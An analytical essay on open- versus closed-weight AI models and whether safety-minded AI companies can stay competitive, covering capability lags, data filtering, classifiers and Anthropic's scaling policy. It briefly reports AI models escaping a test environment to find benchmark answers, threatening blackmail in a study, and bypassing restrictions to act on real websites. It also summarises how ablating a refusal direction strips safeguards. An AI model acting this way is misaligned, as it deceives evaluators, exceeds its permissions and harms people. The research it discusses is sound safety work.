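K3 is some evidence against that claim, because it came from a different company, 19 months later, under stricter rules. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many others tried, and reporters mostly ignore Chinese models that don't come close to the frontier. If someone starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, two successes in two attempts raise their estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds to 3/4. Two successes in twelve attempts lower it to 3/14, or about 21%.

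The two successes are also not independent. Moonshot could read DeepSeek's papers before it trained K3. Both companies may have used American chips obtained despite the controls, and the US government accuses both of distillation. If every success so far has relied on the same hidden input, a second success adds no evidence that companies could manage without it. K3 does make it harder to attribute V3's success to something specific to DeepSeek, such as High-Flyer's early purchase of A100s.

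Another model from a company like Moonshot would do little to test the claim that a developer needs large total compute. A much better test would be a strong model from a developer that had never owned or rented more than a few thousand chips and had not trained on a rival model's answers.

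## Openness: whether safety or progress requires open or closed models

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. People disagree about which practice is better. Both sides claim that safety or progress requires their approach, and their opponents answer with a single counterexample.

| Claim of necessity | Case offered against it |
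|---|---|
| A strong model has to be closed to be commercially viable | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong model whose weights Moonshot gives away |
| Nobody can make an open-weight model acceptably safe | Models trained without texts about dangerous biology |
| Safety research needs open weights | A British government test of OpenAI's closed models |
| Security needs openness, as Linux shows | The iPhone, whose software is mostly closed |

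Supporters of closed models usually make the claims about money and misuse. Supporters of open ones make the claims about research and security.

### How far open-weight models trail

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match K3.1 Pro's score on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before the open model's weights. By December 3 the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

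Neither K3.1 Pro nor Fable 5.1 had changed in the meantime. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If the leading open model is always 64 days behind when it comes out, and a new one replaces it every 100 days, the lag climbs from 64 days to 164 and averages 114, or nearly four months. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, reports an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months (*Open-weight models*).

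The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private figure may be the better guide to ordinary use. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the best open model six or seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

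Even with a ten-month lag, open models are far ahead of anything that existed two years ago, so K3.1 Pro is a strong model by any reasonable standard. It has not yet proved commercially viable, which is the other half of the success criterion.

### Whether their developers earn enough to continue

A developer that gives away its model has to compete with companies that paid nothing to train it. Suppose training costs $100 million, and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. A closed developer that charges $3 makes $2 per million tokens and recovers the training cost after selling 50 trillion tokens. An open developer has to match the price of other hosts, which might be $1.10, and would then have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover the same cost.

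Moonshot has tried to limit this problem through its license. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, K3's license differs from traditional open-weight licenses by putting commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model as a service. If Moonshot's income comes to depend on those obligations, K3 will show that a company can make money from published weights while keeping some control over who sells them, which is a narrower result than most people have in mind when they say that open models are profitable.

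Other developers earn their money elsewhere. Amazon sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers rent its machines to run Ergo. DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund. These companies are counterexamples to the claim that no business can afford to release a strong model, but a start-up with nothing else to sell can't copy them.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, is closer to a test of the claim. The company, then known as Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus reported a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of about 190 million in the first half of 2025. Z.ai was therefore relying on investors' money, which can keep a developer running for years even if its business isn't viable. The figures are old for this industry, and they don't show that openness caused the loss, since closed developers have also lost a great deal of money.

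Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He expects businesses to use them increasingly for repetitive automated work, which would attract more investment. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model trails the closed leader by three index points and costs 60% as much. That low price helps customers, but it doesn't necessarily help the developer. A developer that sold only its open models and funded each new one from the last one's earnings would refute the claim that open models cannot pay for themselves.

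### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, saying that it did not want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

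| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

On this test, the safeguard did what Moonshot wanted. The cuts made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's model, when it would otherwise have been better. It is still a strong model, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). K3.1 Pro is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a developer can't hold back a dangerous skill and still release a model people want. Measuring how much the cuts affected useful skills would require comparing the versions with and without the cuts on coding as well as hacking.

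It doesn't follow that K3.1 Pro is safe. The new training raised the hacking score by 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. A model that solves 81 in 100 of these tasks is not much less of a worry than one that solves 90. The released model solves more than twice as many as K3 did three months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. By that measure, the release did extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot's test measures something different, so both results can be right, but people who defend networks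 will care more about AISI's.

Cuts like these may have a limited effect. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot was trying to make the model better at programming. Kimi's launch post also describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot started with a model that had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about hacking. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. The 81% reflects what the model can do as released, and a determined user may get much more from it.

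Removing hacking material also does nothing about a model that misbehaves without being asked to. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Filtering before pretraining

A better counterexample to the claim that nobody can make open-weight models safe comes from biology. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but a short round of fine-tuning can undo this because the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start, so that the safeguard would survive when strangers retrained the model.

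"Deep Ignorance" trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, a list of suspicious terms first flagged documents in the training text, and a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. This filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, but they did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

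O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. On the paper's measure, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This refutes the claim that every safeguard on an open-weight model can be removed with a little fine-tuning.

When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could still use it. A filter therefore protects best against someone who doesn't know what to look for. It would do less against someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

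For now, it is doubtful that the method would transfer to a model like K3. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that reasons well might work out from ordinary textbooks some of what the filter removed. Someone would have to train a large model with the filter and attack it with a correspondingly large budget, because examining the small models can't settle the question.

How well data filtering works also depends on the domain. Knowledge about a particular pathogen is found in a limited set of documents that most users never need, while knowledge that helps with hacking is spread through the programming text that makes a model useful. Filtering also removes facts more reliably than tendencies such as flattery or deception, which require no special facts. Even in biology, a vaccine researcher may need some of what the filter removed.

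Whether a model is "acceptably safe" depends on what people are willing to accept, as "acceptable cost" did in the dispute over licensed text. Almost anyone would accept the biological risk from a small model with no dangerous knowledge of biology, but many would not accept the hacking risk from K3.1 Pro. Neither case shows whether anyone can make an open-weight frontier model acceptably safe in every respect at once.

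### Safety findings with and without open weights

The strict claim that safety research needs open weights is easy to refute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range to date, a well-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. All three are closed. The blackmail study, in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an employee's affair, also tested a closed model and was conducted by the company that made it.

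Both cases depended on the developer's cooperation. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't arrange, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to test its own model. So these cases refute the strict claim, but not the practical claim that researchers without the companies' help need open weights for much of their work.

Some findings require looking inside a model or changing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed harmful and harmless requests, and found one pattern that distinguished the two. Erasing this pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, so they couldn't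 have done this experiment.

But a company could have done this kind of research on its own closed model. In 2024 Anthropic mapped patterns of activity inside its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and showed that strengthening a pattern changed what the model talked about. Such research requires access to the weights, but the weights don't have to be public. If they aren't, though, outsiders can't check the results. Once a company withdraws an old model, nobody else can repeat an experiment on it, whereas outsiders can still rerun Arditi and colleagues' work.

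The same stranger can use that work to strip the refusals from a model. O'Brien and colleagues needed control over pretraining, which access to weights doesn't provide. Their tests of whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning matter mainly because developers release weights. Some of the safety research that needs open weights is about the dangers of open weights. That research is valuable as long as developers keep releasing weights, but it can't count as a reason for releasing them.

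### The Linux comparison

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, calls it one of the clearest statements of why Meta releases open models. Zuckerberg recalled that the big technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, an operating system. Linux, a free alternative, caught on because people could change it and it cost less. It later became more advanced and more secure as well, and it now runs most of the cloud and most phones. He expected AI to develop the same way, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

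Linux is an existence proof that publishing a system's inner workings doesn't have to make it insecure. It can't show that security requires openness, because one secure open system is only a confirming case. The iPhone is a counterexample to that stronger claim, since its operating system is mostly closed and breaking into it is still difficult and expensive. Zuckerberg made the more modest claim that openness helps security, which Linux supports only if several other things are true.

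Openness is probably part of the reason Linux is secure, as the argument from Linux requires, but large companies also pay engineers to maintain it because their businesses run on it. Open code without such support has done worse. Anyone could inspect the code of OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, but hardly anyone was paid to. A flaw called Heartbleed remained in it for two years until researchers found it in 2014.

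Publishing weights also has to resemble publishing source code. A programmer can read a faulty line of Linux and correct it. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way, though methods like Arditi and colleagues' reveal a little. The training data and training code would be a closer equivalent of source code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include both. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none supplied the description of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

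The comparison between Linux and open models is weakest on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Linux users want security fixes because the flaws put them at risk. But someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version, and if Moonshot published an improved K3.1 Pro, every old copy would still work.

AI is also changing how well the method works for ordinary software. Open projects often publish a fix before it reaches users, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The openness that helped defenders find and repair the flaws also helped the attacker. Linux became secure at a time when turning a fix into an attack took a skilled person days or weeks.

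Zuckerberg also argued, without relying on Linux, that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could hold off small groups of attackers. One case now supports this. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. For Delangue's claim to hold, the success of a company full of AI engineers would have to carry over to hospitals.

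Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing the weights. Meta has not given up on openness, though, because by that October Lambert was listing Muse alongside Llama among the families with downloadable weights. The change of policy doesn't refute the 2024 argument. But the essay's claim that Meta could afford to be open because it didn't make its money by selling access to models was about Meta's business, not security.

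### Releases that nobody can take back

If a company discovers that its closed model is helping criminals, it can add a filter, ban the users or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this. AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports.

A common reply is that people have given such warnings before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no disaster followed. Developers have since published many stronger models, with the same result.

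These releases refute the claim that publishing a powerful model always ends badly. They say much less about the next model, because it will be able to do things that the earlier ones couldn't. Suppose models become dangerous to release above some level of ability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers have released models up to level 60 without harm, so the danger level must be somewhere between 60 and 100. A release at level 70 then has a chance of

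(70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 1/4

of crossing it. The answer is the same whether one harmless model or a thousand had reached level 60. The formula for estimating a success rate from past attempts, (s + 1) / (n + 2), doesn't apply here, because it treats every attempt as a draw from the same lot.

Smaller steps make each release less likely to cross the line, and they may let people notice minor harms before major ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model that causes minor harm, but if the model is open, the developer can only decline to publish the next one. Also, K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month at the start of December, and criminals may need longer than that to learn to use them.

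Withholding a model also deprives people of benefits, whether or not the danger was real. AISI lists private hosting, adapting a model to a particular task, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. These are good reasons to publish small models, but weaker reasons to publish one with nearly three trillion parameters, which no phone could run.

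Withholding a model's weights may also achieve little if someone else soon releases a similar model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, so if Moonshot had kept its weights, an attacker could have used DeepSeek's model. If every developer reasons this way, though, each can use the previous release to justify its own. The reasoning also fails for the most capable open model, as K3.1 Pro was on AISI's ranges.

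The lag between closed and open models gives governments some time to prepare. AISI treats it as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Several months without apparent harm from a closed model are only weak evidence that an open one would be harmless, since the closed model had filters and a company monitoring its users. Those months still leave time to repair the software that such models are best at attacking.

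A developer could also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights only after outsiders had tested it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for just twelve days before publishing the weights, and AISI's results on the cyber ranges appeared about a month after the weights did.

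## Safety and competition: whether one company's success shows that others can follow

Testing a model before release takes time, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Many people conclude that a company has to cut corners on safety to compete. The futurist Amy Webb told Vox in 2024 that a company can't lead the field while truly putting safety first. That August, Sigal Samuel wrote in a Vox article, *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, that Anthropic "was supposed to be the good AI company" but was pushing back on a California bill to regulate AI (quoted on an ethics blog by Currier, 2024).

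Webb's remark is a necessity claim, since it implies that every leading company has put something else ahead of safety. One exception would refute it, though a defender could use the word "truly" to make the no-true-Scotsman reply that the exception doesn't truly put safety first.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers his own company as the exception. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes its aim as "to show that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". He also argues that such a company leads others to follow, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more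 interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

His argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic is competitive.
2. Anthropic is safe in the sense that matters to the dispute.
3. Its safeguards were a real cost.
4. Other companies could do the same, and would.

If Anthropic is competitive and safe despite costly safeguards, Webb's claim is false. The argument for a race to the top also depends on whether other companies can achieve the same result.

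### How competitive and how safe Anthropic is

Few people now doubt that Anthropic is competitive. Its models are among the strongest on sale, and it made its stock market debut in November 2026. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that the company was valued at $380 billion before the debut, and calls it one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up its models.

Safety is harder to judge because people mean different things by it. A company may be more careful than its rivals, keep its own promises, or keep the danger to everyone else acceptably low, and it can do any one of these without the others.

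Anthropic's best-known promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, first published in September 2023. A year later, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company that reports being three days late takes its procedures seriously, but that doesn't show that the procedures are good enough.

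METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose any removals.

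In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

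These incidents are evidence that Anthropic does not reliably control its models. They are weaker evidence that it is less careful than its rivals, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. To compare companies, someone would have to search all their records equally thoroughly.

Some critics think being more careful than rivals isn't enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the "top" that Anthropic is racing toward "woefully inadequate". If safety means an acceptably low risk to everyone, Anthropic is at best a disputed example. It is a much better example of a company that leads while taking more precautions than it has to. That refutes the claim that a company must do only the bare minimum on safety to compete, but Webb's phrase "truly putting safety first" seems to mean more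 than that.

### What the safeguards cost

A safeguard can't show whether a company can afford to put safety ahead of sales if the company gives up nothing for it. Amodei's argument therefore requires that the company gave up some money, speed, capability or sales for the safeguard.

The best measurements concern classifiers, smaller programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic uses them to block help with chemical and biological weapons. They are part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 and which also include protections against theft of a model's weights. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level.)

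Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), described a system that runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing power. This system added about 1% to the computing power needed and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

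Anthropic (2026) says it was able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no total figure. The 1% is only a running cost. Like DeepSeek's figure for its final training run, it excludes researchers' salaries and failed designs. It also excludes the security work. The refusals are probably concentrated among biologists and chemists, who may find the model much less useful than the average user does. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the classifiers, which should reduce this problem.

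So a company does not have to give up this safeguard to compete, at least while it takes as few resources as it does today. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training text took similarly few resources in small models. Rivals can adopt a safeguard more easily when it takes fewer resources, but its use is then weaker evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices.

Delayed releases are a better test. In 2022, Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei calling the decision "very commercially expensive". According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, it probably cost the company billions of dollars, and a race began anyway. The decision shows that a company can give up a great deal of money and still become a leading AI company later.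 It is also a warning about acting alone, because Anthropic bore the cost and the public didn't get the slower race the delay was meant to bring.

A second delay is under way. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that it has paused the general release of new advanced models.

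Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought caution would benefit the company later, or may have been reacting to something else. Either way, the rise makes it harder to present the delay as a painful sacrifice. We will know more about the cost once we see whether rivals gain customers during the delay.

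### Whether other companies followed

Anthropic says that within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and that some companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Amodei's argument predicts this. Dubach replies that the similarity doesn't prove Anthropic caused it, because all the companies were under pressure from regulators.

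A newer example has the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. At the end of that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Amodei, recommended similar steps. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR staff members this access, and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's lead, but given the accord, it might have done the same without Anthropic.

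Anthropic has not always been the first company to take a safety measure. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a two-week pause after its own incident. An embarrassing incident can make a company more careful whether or not a competitor sets an example.

These causes would be easier to separate if companies adopted a practice soon after Anthropic did, without any government having asked for it, and said why. Amodei's recruits could also provide evidence. If he recorded which practices they mentioned and when, outsiders could check whether the companies they turned down later adopted those practices.

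Adopting a framework is also much easier than putting in place the safeguards it requires. A rival with a closed model could use Anthropic's published classifier methods and spend less on research than Anthropic did. A company like Moonshot couldn't rely on those methods, because people who download its models can run them without the classifiers.

Even if other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, they may also develop AI faster to compete with it. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better from the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If better safeguards made each model a fifth less dangerous but the extra competition brought dangerous models a year sooner, the public might be worse off. Nobody has measured either effect, so Anthropic's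 success doesn't show whether its strategy has made the world safer.

### What Anthropic no longer promises to do alone

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't introduce adequate safeguards before reaching the next level of capability.

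Anthropic dropped it when rewriting the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

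Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company that paused might also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it looks likely enough to prepare for.

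The company gives other reasons in the announcement. It had hoped that when a model reached a fixed threshold, this would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth.

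Finally, Anthropic says that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". So the company that people cite as a counterexample to Webb's necessity claim makes one of its own. As an example, Anthropic quotes a report by the research organization RAND, which says that protecting model weights from the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. But one company might get that help without its competitors acting too, so RAND's finding supports only part of Anthropic's claim.

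By the earlier tests for narrowing a claim, the revision does fairly well on timing, because Anthropic announced it before reaching the higher levels. It is less clear about what would refute the new position, since "might prove impossible" is compatible with any outcome. Anthropic could give critics something to check by listing the safeguards it had tried to introduce alone and what stopped it. The revision also means that nobody can cite Anthropic as proof that a company can safely handle much more powerful models without cooperation, because Anthropic itself doubts it.

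Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its competitors. It promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. The term covers models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that mark a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

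Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. That may be the usual case, since *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may also matter soon, because *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

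Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it said in an April update to the policy. No promise required the six-week delay, for example. But employees, customers and rivals can rely on a promise in advance, unlike a voluntary delay, and a promise binds the company when it has the most to lose by stopping.

Several critics think Anthropic is now part of the problem. In November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a statement condemning it for a "reckless race" to AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Mowshowitz is less sweeping, and writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. That record fits a company that makes sacrifices when it can bear them, which lends some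 support to Webb's view of the effects of competition.

### The first careful company and the fifth

An example shows why one company's success may not carry over to the others. Suppose five similar AI companies share a market worth $100 million a year in profit before safety costs. Customers who value safety account for $30 million of this. They buy only from careful companies, if there are any, and split their business equally among them. The other customers account for $70 million and split their business equally among all five. Being careful costs a company $6 million a year.

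If no company is careful, each earns $20 million. The first company to become careful earns $14 million from ordinary customers and all $30 million from customers who value safety. It has $38 million left after paying for its safeguards.

| Careful companies | Each careful company earns | Each careless company earns | Gain to the latest company to become careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None exist | $20 million | None |
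| 1 | $38 million | $14 million | $18 million |
| 2 | $23 million | $14 million | $9 million |
| 3 | $18 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $15.5 million | $14 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $14 million | None exist | $0 |

The fifth company wins $6 million of business from customers who value safety and spends $6 million on safeguards, so it gains nothing. The first company's success refutes the claim that no careful company can compete, but that company succeeded because it had those customers to itself.

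Amodei could fairly point out that four of the five companies became careful without any law. That depends on the cost. From the second company on, the gain to the kth careful company, in millions of dollars, is

30/k − c,

where c is the cost of the safeguards. If they cost $20 million, the first company still gains $4 million, but the second would lose $5 million, so the race stops at one. This fits what Anthropic says about its own policy. Cheap safeguards like the classifiers may spread through competition, while a company that introduces much more expensive ones may find that nobody follows.

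The $30 million is probably too generous for the most serious dangers. Customers notice when a model gives unreliable answers or deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor. But a customer who uses a model to write advertisements benefits little directly from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a weapon. And if customers can't tell which companies are careful, a careless company can win them with advertising alone. Recruits may judge better than customers because they know more about the field, which is a point in favor of Amodei's story about hiring.

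### How a common rule changes the result

Now suppose that better safeguards cost $12 million, and that each careless company costs every company in the industry, including itself, an average of $4 million a year. For example, its accidents might frighten customers away from AI altogether. Everything else stays the same.

| Careful companies | Each careful company earns | Each careless company earns |
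|---|---|---|
| 0 | None exist | $0 |
| 1 | $16 million | −$2 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $4 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $5.5 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $8 million | None exist |

Without a rule, three of the five companies become careful. A fourth stays careless because becoming careful would reduce its profit from $6 million to $5.5 million. If a rule makes all five careful, each earns $8 million, which is more than any of them earns when only three are careful. All five could therefore sincerely support the rule, even though some of them would not be careful without it.

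That result depends on the harm to the industry. If careless companies harmed only the public, the rule would still protect the public, but all five companies would earn less than without it, so we should expect them to resist it.

The rule also needs enforcement, because once all five companies are careful, any one of them can raise its profit from $8 million to $16 million by secretly dropping its safeguards. It saves $12 million, loses $4 million to the harm it causes, and keeps its share of the customers who value safety, since they don't know the safeguards are gone. The example supports Amodei's claim that outside evaluators with employee-like access are the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

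The outcome also depends on which companies the rule covers. If it binds only four of the five companies, each of those four earns $5.5 million and the fifth earns $10 million. This is the usual worry about a rule that binds American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which leaves only a little room for delay.

Several groups called for common limits in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic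 could take only the first of these steps alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait of its own. The gap is about what the example would lead us to expect, since a company will accept some delay alone and several times as much if its rivals have to delay too.

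On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

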